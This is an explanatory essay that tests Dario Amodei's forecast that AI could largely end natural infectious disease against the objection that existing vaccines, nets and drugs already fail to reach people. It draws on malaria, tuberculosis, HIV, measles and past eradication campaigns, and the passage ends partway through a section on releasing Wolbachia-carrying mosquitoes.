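# Amodei's promise that AI could largely end infectious disease, and the delivery objection

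## What Amodei predicted about infectious disease

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, describes what the world might look like if advanced AI arrives and everything goes right. Amodei predicts that AI will bring reliable ways to prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease within five to ten years of reaching a certain level of ability. The delivery objection is that bed nets, vaccines and drugs against many of these diseases already exist but still fail to reach many of the people who need them, so money, logistics and politics may limit progress more than a shortage of inventions does. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what Amodei predicted, because the essay makes one forecast about inventing tools and another about getting them to people, and Amodei is not equally confident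 in both.

Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience but claims only to be "an informed amateur" in economic development. He calls the predictions guesses that could easily be wrong. He attributes his sense of urgency to the death of his father in 2006, from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later (Fortune, 2025). The delivery objection concerns patients who lack treatments that other people already have, rather than those who, like his father, needed one that had not yet been invented.

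### Powerful AI and the limits on intelligence

Amodei's five-to-ten-year period starts when what he calls powerful AI arrives. By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and it can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and people. Its developers could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In 2024 Amodei thought such a system could come as early as 2026, or much later. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he judged it likely to arrive if the trend in AI capabilities held for another year or two. On that estimate, the five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2038.

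Even millions of geniuses would have to wait for cells to grow. To think about such limits Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Returns to intelligence, in the same way, are how much faster or better a task goes when someone applies more intelligence to it and everything else stays the same. He lists five factors that can keep those returns low:

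- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them, and cleverer physicists might do little better.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound, so even a vastly better forecaster sees only slightly further ahead.
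- Constraints from humans. These include legal requirements on clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples of sound technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these limits to be strict at first and then to loosen as AI finds ways around them, except for physical laws. He writes that the main limits in biology are data, physical speed and complexity. He says human constraints, which the delivery objection is mostly about, play a role "at a later stage, when clinical trials are involved". At this point in the argument he does not mention the clinics, budgets and health workers that a product needs after its trial succeeds.

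### From a few discoveries to a compressed century

Amodei's case for rapid progress rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are often new techniques for measuring or altering living things. Examples include CRISPR, a method of editing genes, and mRNA vaccines, which give cells genetic instructions for making a piece of a pathogen. Designers can quickly adapt these vaccines to new targets.

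He then claims that such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. He bases this on how past discoveries were made. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Some came decades later than they might have. Scientists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took about 25 years for anyone to see that it could serve as a general gene editor. Successful projects were often scrappy ones that few people believed in, so large budgets cannot be the whole explanation. And most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. Powerful AI would supply the missing talent. Amodei stresses that it would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, has robots or people run them, and invents new methods, rather than a data-analysis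 tool.

Progress at ten times the usual rate would fit 50 to 100 years of advances into five to ten years. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into a single year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish.

The multiplication depends on an assumption about the rest of biology. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half keeps its old pace. Ten years would then yield about 55 years of progress, 50 from the discoveries and five from everything else. To reach his upper figure of 100, Amodei assumes that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from" the discoveries. This is plausible for laboratory work, but becomes less so further from the laboratory, in trials, factories and clinics.

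Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need a very large study to detect a small effect. Drugs that work very well get approved faster. Regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines against COVID, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. If each drug takes about a year and many go forward in parallel, five to ten years leaves room for the few rounds of trial and error he expects. But COVID was a favourable case, because rich countries were in an emergency and badly wanted the vaccines. A vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people may not be approved as quickly.

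Much of Amodei's argument depends on its last step, the claim that biomedical products are cumbersome to develop but afterwards "generally are successfully deployed and used". He contrasts them with the many technologies that work well but fail for social reasons, and credits the writer Matthew Yglesias with suggesting the point. He gives no figures for the claim and does not say which countries he has in mind. Later in the same essay he writes that "many existing health interventions have not yet been applied everywhere in the world". Both statements can be true if the first describes places that can pay for new medicine and run a health service. But in that case, the first lends little support to any forecast about diseases whose victims mostly live elsewhere.

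### A forecast about tools

Amodei's full prediction is "reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease". He extrapolates from medicine's enormous advances against infection in the 20th century, arguing that another century's worth of progress might more or less finish the job. He adds that mRNA technology already points towards "vaccines for anything". He does not discuss malaria, tuberculosis or HIV individually, and he says his list of medical predictions follows no rigorous methodology.

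In a footnote to the word "nearly", Amodei says that fast-evolving diseases could be especially difficult, such as multidrug-resistant strains that keep becoming more resistant in hospitals, and that these might prevent medicine from getting to 100%. The word "natural" also narrows the claim by excluding pathogens that people engineer as weapons, which he treats as one of the risks of AI.

Whether such tools would end infectious disease is a separate question, and public health uses three terms for the possible outcomes. Control means reducing cases or deaths to a level that a community accepts, through measures that must continue. Elimination means stopping transmission of a disease within a country or region, with continued effort to keep it out. Eradication means the permanent worldwide absence of a disease in nature, as with smallpox. Amodei uses the words more loosely (he writes that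 smallpox was "fully eliminated"), but he does distinguish regional from global success.

An excellent vaccine can exist without producing any of these outcomes. Its efficacy is the share of cases or deaths it prevents among people who receive it properly. Its effect on a population also depends on coverage, the share of people needing the vaccine who receive it. A vaccine with 90% efficacy and 40% coverage directly prevents about 36% of the cases that would otherwise occur, plus any it prevents because vaccinated people infect fewer others. Amodei's prediction of "reliable prevention and treatment" is about efficacy. He acknowledges in the same passage that some places might get rid of infectious disease while others do not. He thinks worldwide eradication will depend on poverty and inequality, which he discusses later in the essay.

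### A less confident forecast about delivery

Amodei begins that later part, which is about economic development, by conceding that developing a cure is different from eradicating the disease. He points out that output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. He would regard it as "a terrible moral failure" if AI improved health and growth in rich countries while doing little for poor ones.

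Amodei is more confident that AI can invent fundamental technologies than that it can reduce inequality or raise economic growth, because economies are complex and involve many human constraints. For example, corruption and poverty reinforce each other, and some people may distrust treatments that work.

Of these more doubtful areas, Amodei is "perhaps most optimistic" about the distribution of health interventions. Campaigns have eradicated smallpox and, in his account, nearly eradicated polio and guinea worm. He thinks AI could improve the planning and logistics of such campaigns, and that some new tools, such as single-dose vaccines or modified mosquitoes, would be easier to distribute. He considers five to ten years a reasonable time for "a good fraction (maybe 50%)" of AI-driven health benefits to reach even the poorest countries.

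The 50% figure is hard to test because Amodei does not say whether it refers to people reached, deaths averted or something else. The deadline is also tight, because his guess covers the same five to ten years after powerful AI in which scientists would be inventing the tools. If powerful AI yields a malaria vaccine in the eighth year, health services have two years left to deliver it. Reaching 50% on time would be an enormous gain in health, but a disease that still causes a large part of its former harm is presumably still spreading, so the poorest countries could meet Amodei's delivery forecast without eliminating the disease.

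Amodei also writes that "a good goal might be" for the developing world to be substantially healthier, five to ten years after powerful AI, than the developed world is today. He presents this as an aim rather than a forecast. He says reaching it would take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy, and he warns that success is not guaranteed. He is less worried about people who refuse new medicine, which he calls the opt-out problem. He thinks most people eventually adopt a useful technology, and he suspects the problem will fade.

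As Anthropic describes them, neglected tropical diseases don't fit neatly as a problem of either inventing treatments or delivering them. On its page about beneficial deployments, the company says that hundreds of millions of people contract these diseases each year and that surveillance is too thin to guide intervention. It also says that scientists already understand the biology of many of these diseases well enough to develop drugs or diagnostics, unlike Alzheimer's disease and various cancers, which still need basic research. If this is right, many neglected diseases are not held back by a lack of scientific insight, but somebody has to pay to turn existing knowledge into products and then distribute them.

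### What Amodei has said since

Amodei's caution about poverty has been less prominent in 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported on Anthropic's partnerships with two research institutes and summarised the vision in Amodei's essay as including "near-universal prevention of infectious disease". This is a stronger claim about how many people prevention would reach than Amodei had made.

In his June essay on policy, Amodei treats drug approval as the main obstacle to AI's medical benefits. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to "simply jam or overload this system" unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to prepare now to accept, for instance, AI predictions of toxicity and trials that recruit fewer patients because existing data replace part of the comparison group. His 2024 forecast now looks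 more conditional, because it relied partly on a delay of about one year per drug, and he now says that reform is necessary to avoid a jam.

Amodei mentions developing countries in only one bullet point of the June essay, about sharing AI's benefits within a coalition of democracies. His example is again about approval, that AI-enabled drugs could get through testing faster if countries harmonised their rules. He names no infectious disease and does not discuss how poor countries would pay for medicines or distribute them. This omission may not mean he had changed his mind, since he was writing mainly about American policy. But American lawmakers also vote on foreign health aid, so delivery would have been relevant.

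By August Amodei was conceding that AI firms "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", in a post quoted in Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). He kept the same timetable in September, after Claude had found a molecular machine that may offer a new way of editing genes, predicting that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). A Chinese-language report, Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), adds his condition that AI be applicable at every stage of biomedical research and development, all of which come before distribution.

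Amodei's boldest wording dates from November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a video for investors, he said that "things like cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness" would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Infectious disease is not on that list, though "things like" leaves the list open, but it does appear in the founders' letter to investors. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the founders' statement that AI will speed up medicine, "potentially curing" a series of diseases that includes "the major infectious diseases". The letter's wording is more careful than the video's. Calling a disease a relic means that people no longer suffer from it, which is more than Amodei claimed in 2024. He had then predicted only improved treatment for heart disease, and had counted his timeline from the arrival of powerful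 AI.

Doctors objected at once. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Other medical critics pointed to the length of clinical trials, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). These critics dispute whether the cures will exist in time, but the delivery objection would stand even if Amodei were right about that.

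## The delivery objection and the evidence for it

People who raise the delivery objection can grant Amodei every invention he forecasts. They dispute what the inventions would achieve. Their argument has four premises:

1. Effective tools already exist for the main infectious killers.
2. Most of the remaining deaths occur because those tools do not reach people.
3. New tools would meet the same obstacles.
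4. AI cannot remove the obstacles.

If all four claims are true, AI could produce excellent vaccines and drugs and infectious disease would still continue. The claims about existing tools and present deaths can be tested against health statistics. The claims about new tools and about AI are predictions, which could prove wrong if new tools are easier to deliver or if AI improves the institutions that deliver them.

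The delivery objection concerns what happens after a product becomes available, whereas the medical critics argue that biology and clinical trials are too slow to make it available soon. Faster trials would not help a child in a district where nobody has ordered the vaccine. The malaria vaccine R21, for example, has already passed its trials. *Malaria Vaccines*, an account of the rollout by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports that the manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, can make about 100 million doses a year and was waiting for orders in 2024.

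### Where the argument comes from

The four premises combine arguments that different people have made for different purposes. Amodei says the economist Tyler Cowen and Matthew Yglesias have raised a related worry, that social factors and a lack of real-world data might limit progress so much that greater intelligence would add little, though he doesn't think either of them fully holds this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly to new technology. They are writing about the adoption of AI, but a similar point applies to a vaccine that AI has helped to design.

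An older version of the objection was aimed at Grand Challenges in Global Health, a programme the Gates Foundation launched in 2003 to pay scientists to solve technical problems such as making better vaccines. The public health historian Anne-Emanuelle Birn argued in *Gates's grandest challenge* (2005) that the programme treated health as a product of technical fixes and neglected the economic and political conditions that make people ill.

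One can accept much of this and still want more inventions. The Center for Global Development documents the delivery problems of malaria vaccines in detail, but argues that the new vaccines justify spending more on malaria because they are another good way to use the money.

### How good the existing tools are

Measles fits the first premise best. The first vaccine dates from 1963, and vaccination prevented more than 60 million deaths between 2000 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *Why is measles making a global comeback?* (2026). Annual deaths fell by 91% over the same period, to about 72,000.

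Tuberculosis fits the delivery objection less well. According to *WHO report* (Smith, 2026), treatment succeeds in about 90% of patients whose bacteria respond to the standard drugs, and in about 70% of those whose bacteria resist rifampicin, the most effective of them. Even the newer regimens for resistant tuberculosis take six months. The only licensed vaccine, BCG, is about a century old and gives adults little reliable protection. HIV has no vaccine, and the drugs that suppress the virus do not cure the infection.

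The tools for preventing malaria protect only partly. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends two vaccines. In trials among young children in places with year-round transmission, R21 had an efficacy of 75% against clinical malaria at 12 months. The older vaccine, RTS,S, had an efficacy of 56% at 12 months and 36% at 48 months. When health services in parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduced RTS,S, child deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13%, according to WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025). This is a large effect for one vaccine, but it falls far short of ending malaria.

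The tools also become less effective over time. WHO reports that 48 of the 53 countries that checked between 2020 and 2024 found mosquitoes resistant to pyrethroids, the insecticides on ordinary bed nets. Manufacturers have mostly switched to nets with added ingredients, which rose from 10% of shipments to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 to 84% in 2024. Researchers have confirmed partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the main malaria drugs, in four African countries and suspect it in four more. In 42 countries, some parasites lack a gene that common rapid tests rely on to detect infection. Even with perfect delivery, a health service would need new products to maintain its present results.

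The first premise therefore holds better for preventing deaths than for ending diseases. Prompt treatment with a working drug saves most malaria patients, but it doesn't stop mosquitoes from infecting them again.

### How many people the tools miss

Malaria caused an estimated 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. About 95% of the deaths were in WHO's African region, and children under five accounted for three quarters of those. Since 2015, cases per 1,000 people at risk have risen from 59 to 64, although WHO's strategy called for a fall to about 18.

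Coverage is low for almost every tool. In sub-Saharan Africa, 47% of people at risk slept under a treated net in 2024, a share that has barely changed since 2015. The proportion of feverish children taken to a health provider and diagnosed has risen, but only to 47%. In 34 African countries, 45% of eligible pregnant women and girls received the recommended three doses of preventive medicine, against a target of 80%. Vaccination is growing from a small base. Vaccination services had reached 2.1 million children by the end of 2024, and by April 2026, 25 countries were rolling out vaccines intended to protect 10 million children a year, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026).

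These figures do not show how many of the dead had gone without. Suppose, for illustration, that a net halves a person's risk of dying of malaria and that people with and without nets are otherwise alike. If 47% of people have nets, the 53% without them suffer about 69% of the deaths, so most deaths occur among people whom nets do not reach, as the second premise claims. But giving everyone a net would cut total deaths by only about 35%, because a net would still leave half the risk.

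The Center for Global Development reached a similar proportion for vaccines using a different method. It estimated in 2024 that under existing plans about 2.5 million unvaccinated children would die of malaria by 2030, and that wider use of the vaccines could save roughly 800,000 of them but not the other 1.7 million. The second premise can therefore be true of each tool separately even if delivery isn't enough to end the disease. Combining nets, vaccines, preventive drugs and prompt treatment would save far more people than any of them alone.

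For tuberculosis, the delivery gap is easier to compare with the limits of the drugs. An estimated 10.6 million people fell ill in 2025, and 1.13 million died. Health services diagnosed and reported 79% of those who fell ill. If treatment succeeds for 90% of them, about 71% of patients are both found and successfully treated. Finding everyone would raise this to 90%, while perfect drugs with no better diagnosis would raise it only to 79%. The gap is much wider for rifampicin-resistant disease, where 42% of patients started treatment and, at a 70% success rate, about 29% complete it successfully. These figures are approximate because the treatment results come from earlier years and some patients recover without appearing in official records. They still support the second premise more strongly than the malaria figures do.

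Cost keeps patients away even from treatments that work. Smith reports that across 41 national surveys, an average of 47% of households affected by tuberculosis faced direct and indirect costs totaling more than a fifth of their annual income.

### What delivery costs

WHO estimates that the world spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, 42% of the $9.3 billion its strategy called for by 2025. Shetty (2026) reports in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* that tuberculosis programmes had $6.6 billion in 2025, 30% of the annual target for 2027.

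The malaria vaccine R21 is an example of how such shortfalls affect Nigeria, which has about a third of the world's malaria deaths. In 2024 R21 cost $3.90 a dose, or $15.60 for the four doses a child needs. Pilots of RTS,S, another malaria vaccine, spent a further $2.75 a dose on rollout, such as training health workers and informing parents. At that rate, the full cost of R21 would be $26.60 a child. Nigeria's government spends about $10 a person on health each year.

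That comparison makes the vaccine look less affordable than it is, because the budget covers everyone and only young children need the vaccine. Nigeria has roughly one birth a year for every 30 people, so vaccinating every new infant would cost about 90 cents per Nigerian, or 9% of the government's health budget. The Center for Global Development thinks the $2.75 figure is probably far too high for a national programme, and without any rollout costs the share would be about 5%. Even 5% is a lot to spend on one partly effective vaccine against one disease.

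An eligibility rule made matters worse. Gavi, the international alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines, set its income threshold at $1,810 per person, and Nigeria's income per person in 2023 was $1,930. Nigeria therefore qualified for only limited help, although its health budget was still very small. Gavi's funders could change that rule, but a better vaccine or a faster trial would not.

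### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign aid had been paying for much of this work, with international sources supplying 56% of malaria funding in 2024. Official development assistance fell by 21% from 2024 to 2025, according to WHO. The US government abruptly stopped paying for essential malaria work in 2025, though it later resumed some funding. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has cut its country allocations for 2026 to 2028 by an average of 18%, according to *Southern Africa* (2026), an allAfrica analysis by the malaria researcher Jaishree Raman.

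The cuts are an unplanned test of the objection, because they shrank the money for delivering medical tools while the tools stayed the same. The results so far are mixed. Raman links scaled-back programmes to rising malaria cases in Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda. But floods also spread malaria in southern Africa in early 2026, and Mozambique's cases in the first six weeks of that year were 55% higher than a year earlier. Most campaigns to distribute nets and preventive drugs stayed on track in 2025.

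Donor funding for tuberculosis fell by 14% in 2025, but other sources more than replaced it, and total funding rose by 9%. WHO found no clear harm to diagnosis or treatment that year, Shetty reports. This is some evidence that countries can protect a programme when donors withdraw funding. The malaria data are less reassuring because the cuts also led countries to cancel or postpone most of their planned surveys, which makes harm harder to detect.

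### What better delivery has achieved

Burkina Faso's results suggest how much a country can do with existing tools. Recorded malaria cases fell by 32%, from about 10.8 million in 2024 to 7.3 million in 2025, and recorded deaths fell by 44%, from 3,523 to 1,979, according to Human Progress' *Burkina Faso Celebrates Malaria Vaccine Impact*. In 2025 the country distributed around 15 million nets, sprayed homes in nine districts and killed mosquito larvae in twelve, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). Community workers and families also destroyed more than two million mosquito breeding sites. Vaccination began in 27 districts in 2024 but did not reach every district until August 2025, so it can explain only part of the fall.

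Malawi reported about 1.8 million malaria cases in the first half of 2026, down a quarter from 2.4 million a year earlier. In allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026), the head of the country's malaria programme credits nets and public awareness campaigns. Neither country had a comparison group, and malaria varies with the weather, so some of the improvement may be luck.

Even taken at face value, these gains would not end malaria soon. Both countries aim to eliminate it by 2030, but Burkina Faso would still record about a million cases that year even if it repeated its 32% fall every year.

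Namibia shows that a malaria programme can treat patients well and still fail to stop transmission. The country recorded 122,612 cases and 122 deaths between January and early September 2026. An outside review found that diagnosis and treatment were strong but mosquito control lagged. Xinhua's *Malaria kills 122 in Namibia as cases top 122,000* (2026) reports that the previous campaign to spray homes with insecticide reached about 40% of targeted households, against a recommended 85%. The health ministry blames low participation by households, which a larger insecticide budget might not fix.

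### Efficacy multiplied by coverage

Multiplying efficacy by coverage also shows how much invention and delivery could each contribute. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any particular disease.

| Change | Efficacy | Coverage | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Better tool | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Better delivery | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

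The better tool nearly doubles the number of lives saved without any improvement in delivery, so the objection does not mean that new inventions would achieve little. But 62% of the original deaths would still occur, which is hard to reconcile with an end to infectious disease. Each improvement also increases the benefit of the other. Raising efficacy from 50% to 95% averts another 18% of the original deaths when coverage is 40%, and another 40.5% when coverage is 90%.

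The formula assumes that the people a tool reaches face the same risk as everyone else. But the children health services miss often live in the poorest or most dangerous places, so actual results may be worse than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out any effect on transmission.

### Why stopping a disease is harder

Whether a disease dies out depends on how readily it spreads. Epidemiologists measure this with R0, the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each case leads to R0 × (1 − p) new ones. The disease declines when that number is below one, which happens when p exceeds 1 − 1/R0.

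R0 for measles is usually estimated at 12 to 18, so 92% to 94% of people must be immune to stop it spreading. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97% of recipients, so the coverage needed is 94% to 97%. Health agencies aim for at least 95% in every community, as Gavi's *Measles is making a comeback in some countries* explains. A vaccine that protected only 75% of recipients could not stop measles by itself, even if every child received it. So ending a disease can require a better tool as well as better delivery. Malaria needs more complicated models, since mosquitoes carry it and infection gives only partial immunity.

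Worldwide, 84% of children received a first dose of measles vaccine in 2025, and 77% received a second. In low-income countries the figures were 69% and 57%, according to Global Issues' *Measles deaths hit historic low* (2026). This coverage is enough to prevent most deaths but not to stop the virus, which infected almost 10 million people that year. National and regional averages can also hide local gaps. South-East Asia had the highest first-dose coverage of any WHO region, at 96%, but also nearly half of the world's cases.

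Money explains only part of the shortfall. High-income countries reached 91% for the second dose, which is still too low because measles is so contagious that about one refusal in 20 is enough to let it spread. In November 2026 the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their official status as countries that had eliminated measles. Large outbreaks had spread among groups of unvaccinated people in North America, where some parents refuse the vaccine. Amodei expects refusal of useful medicine to fade as people get used to it, but these parents still refuse a vaccine that has been available for more than 60 years.

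## First reply: new tools can be easier to deliver

Amodei replies to the delivery objection that some biological advances make distribution much simpler, so new tools may not meet the same obstacles as existing ones. His main example is malaria, which he says has been hard to eradicate because people need treatment every time they catch it. A vaccine given once would avoid the repeated treatment. He also suggests targeting the animals that carry some diseases, either by releasing mosquitoes that cannot transmit the disease or by using genetic engineering to wipe the mosquitoes out. This would take "one or a few centralized actions", whereas a conventional campaign has to treat millions of people individually.

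If Amodei is right, a laboratory could raise coverage as well as efficacy by designing a product that is easier for clinics to deliver and for patients to use.

### What fewer doses change

Today's malaria vaccines are hard to deliver because each child needs four doses. A child gets the first three about a month apart, starting at around five months of age, and the fourth roughly a year later. If 85% of children turned up for each dose, only 52% would receive all four (0.85⁴), while a one-dose vaccine would reach 85%. At R21's efficacy of 75%, the four-dose schedule would prevent about 39% of cases and a single dose 64%. A one-dose vaccine with an efficacy of only 46% would prevent as many cases as the four-dose one.

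This calculation probably exaggerates the benefit. Parents who bring a child once are more likely than others to come back, and a child who misses the fourth dose keeps some protection from the first three. A simpler schedule also doesn't help children who never see a health worker. In *Vaccines in a Changing Global Health Landscape with Seth Berkley* (Glennerster, 2026), Berkley, a former head of Gavi, discusses the roughly 10% of children worldwide who receive no vaccines. Many live in urban slums, have fled their homes or belong to groups that their governments deliberately neglect. Unless health services find these children, even a perfect one-dose vaccine would reach only about 90% of children.

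Amodei is correct that researchers are working on one-dose malaria vaccines, but none is close to routine use. In a small Dutch trial, volunteers received a single round of bites from mosquitoes carrying genetically weakened parasites. When researchers exposed them to ordinary malaria six weeks later, nine out of ten were protected, compared with none of the five who had received a placebo. The result is striking, but clinics cannot store a vaccine delivered by mosquito bites, and six weeks is too short to show lasting protection. Natural malaria infection does not give lasting immunity, so a one-dose vaccine that protected for life would have to produce longer-lasting immunity than infection does.

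Ready-made antibodies are further along in development. In a trial among children aged six to ten in Mali, one injection of the antibody L9LS at the higher dose prevented 77% of clinical malaria over six months. A single visit would cover a rainy season, but health workers would have to return every year.

### A twice-yearly injection against HIV

HIV prevention offers better evidence about design because a simpler product is already in use. Until recently, most people who wanted protection had to take a daily pill, which US regulators approved in 2012. *Ending AIDS is within reach* (Kraus and Andre, 2026) reports that the pill reduces the risk of infection by 44% to 90%, depending mainly on whether people take it every day. Lenacapavir, approved for HIV prevention in June 2025, replaces the daily pill with an injection every six months. It is nearly 100% effective, according to The Global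 Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026).

South Africa began offering the injection in June 2026, and 98.5% of HIV-negative people given a choice took it over the pill, according to an analysis by the Bhekisisa Centre for Health Journalism in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). The health minister had worried that people would confuse it with a COVID vaccine and refuse it. By 7 September, 55,123 people had started the injection, the health department reported in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026).

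Only about 8% of the country's public clinics offered the injection. If every clinic had attracted patients at the same rate, about 690,000 people would have started it in three months. The number would be lower in practice, since the department presumably began with busy clinics, but a shortage of clinics and doses seems to limit use more than a lack of demand does.

The injection makes adherence much easier, but patients still have to come back for each dose. In countries that started earlier, such as Zambia and Eswatini, up to 85% return on time for their second injection. If 85% returned on time for every later injection too, only 23% would get all of their first ten injections, which cover five years, on schedule. The loss of protection would be smaller than this suggests, because people who come late can restart with the help of a few tablets, and some people stop because they are no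 longer at risk.

Wide use of lenacapavir would not end HIV either, although the drug is almost perfectly effective and patients want it. South Africa had an estimated 134,000 new infections in 2025. Researchers at Wits University in Johannesburg calculate that the country could roughly halve this, to about 65,000 a year, by 2043 if between one and two million people received the drug at least once a year until then.

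### What past eradication campaigns needed

Smallpox is the strongest historical case for Amodei's reply. Edward Jenner developed the vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case was in 1977. For much of that time the vaccine was hard to use in hot countries, because the liquid form spoiled within days. In the early 1950s the British scientist Leslie Collier worked out how to freeze-dry it in large quantities, and the dried vaccine could last a month at 37°C. In the 1960s the American microbiologist Benjamin Rubin designed a forked needle that held one drop of vaccine between two prongs. It used about a quarter as much vaccine as earlier methods, and a volunteer could learn to use it in minutes.

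Both inventions made the vaccine easier to transport and give, though no more protective. A campaign that WHO intensified in 1967 then eradicated smallpox in ten years. This is good evidence against the claim that new tools always meet the same obstacles.

But rich countries had managed without them. The United States eliminated smallpox with the older vaccine and needles, and had its last outbreak in 1949. Better design helped most where health services were weak, which supports Amodei, but the campaign also needed thousands of workers to find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. Smallpox was unusually suited to this approach because every patient had a visible rash, no animals carried the virus and one dose protected people for years. Most estimates of R0 for smallpox fall between 3.5 and 6, so immunity in 71% to 83% of people was enough to stop it spreading, well below the level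 that measles requires.

The campaign against Guinea worm shows how much delivery can achieve with almost no new technology. People catch this parasite by drinking water that contains infected water fleas, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through the skin. No vaccine or drug exists. Health workers gave villagers cloth filters, treated ponds to kill the fleas and persuaded patients to stay out of drinking water. Annual human cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. But the campaign has taken 40 years, and the worm now also infects several hundred animals a year, mostly dogs in Chad and neighbouring countries. Cloth filters do not protect dogs that eat infected fish, so a new tool might help finish the campaign.

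Polio is harder for Amodei to explain, because its vaccine is already about as easy to deliver as a vaccine can be. The oral version is cheap, and a volunteer gives it as two drops in a child's mouth. When the eradication campaign began in 1988, polio paralysed about 350,000 children a year. In 2026, Afghanistan had 42 cases of wild polio by 24 October (Herriman, 2026, *Afghanistan reports 6 wild poliovius cases in past week*). Pakistan had 11 by the beginning of December (Herriman, 2026, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*).

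Polio drops are easy to give, but children need them repeatedly. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026) describes Pakistan's third nationwide vaccination campaign of the year, which aims to reach more than 45 million children in one week in December. Teams work in areas where militants attack them and some parents refuse the vaccine. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the 53 known cases suggest something like 10,000 infections, most of them in people who never felt seriously ill.

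Amodei wrote in 2024 that polio and guinea worm were each down to "less than 100 cases per year". This is true of guinea worm, and it was just true of wild polio, which ended that year with 99 cases. But it leaves out polio that comes from the vaccine. The oral drops are so easy to give because they contain live, weakened virus, but where many children are unvaccinated, this virus can pass from child to child until it regains the ability to paralyse. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) gives 183 cases for Africa in 2026, though it also calls them detections, which can include virus found in sewage. If only a third of them were paralysed children, polio would still have passed 100 cases this year.

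The failed campaign against malaria is a warning to both sides. DDT, the insecticide it relied on, was an easier tool in Amodei's sense. Earlier insecticides needed weekly spraying, while DDT stayed effective on a wall for months, and Sardinia used it to eliminate malaria in four years. According to Works in Progress' *Why we didn’t get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), WHO launched a worldwide eradication programme in 1955 on the premise that existing tools were good enough and only execution mattered. Scientists left research to manage spraying, and WHO issued detailed manuals that every country had to follow.

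Several countries did eliminate malaria, including Spain, Jamaica and Taiwan. But mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT, and the United States, which had supplied more than 85% of the programme's special fund, stopped contributing in 1963. WHO had left sub-Saharan Africa out of the main programme because transmission was so intense and health services so limited, and in 1969 it abandoned worldwide eradication. DDT was an easier tool, but it had succeeded where malaria was already easiest to eliminate, and the decision to neglect research left nothing to replace it as it lost effectiveness.

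### Changing the mosquito instead of treating people

Amodei's more ambitious proposal would not require reaching patients at all. Its best-tested form uses Wolbachia, a bacterium that lives inside many insects. When scientists put it into *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue, the virus grows poorly in the insect. Wolbachia passes from mothers to their offspring, although Amodei writes that the released mosquitoes would infect the others. It spreads because females that carry it can breed with any male, while females without it lay eggs that don't hatch if they mate with a male that carries it. The descendants of the females with Wolbachia therefore gradually take over.

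To test this, researchers divided the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta into 24 areas and released the mosquitoes in 12 of them, chosen at random. In results published in 2021, dengue was 77% less common in the treated areas than in the others, and hospital admissions for it were 86% lower. Residents were protected whether or not they had ever visited a clinic. But teams had to put out containers of mosquito eggs every two weeks for several months, often in people's gardens, which required the owners' permission. The method works against dengue and related viruses. Different mosquitoes spread malaria, and nobody has yet shown in the field that releasing Wolbachia can stop them from spreading it.

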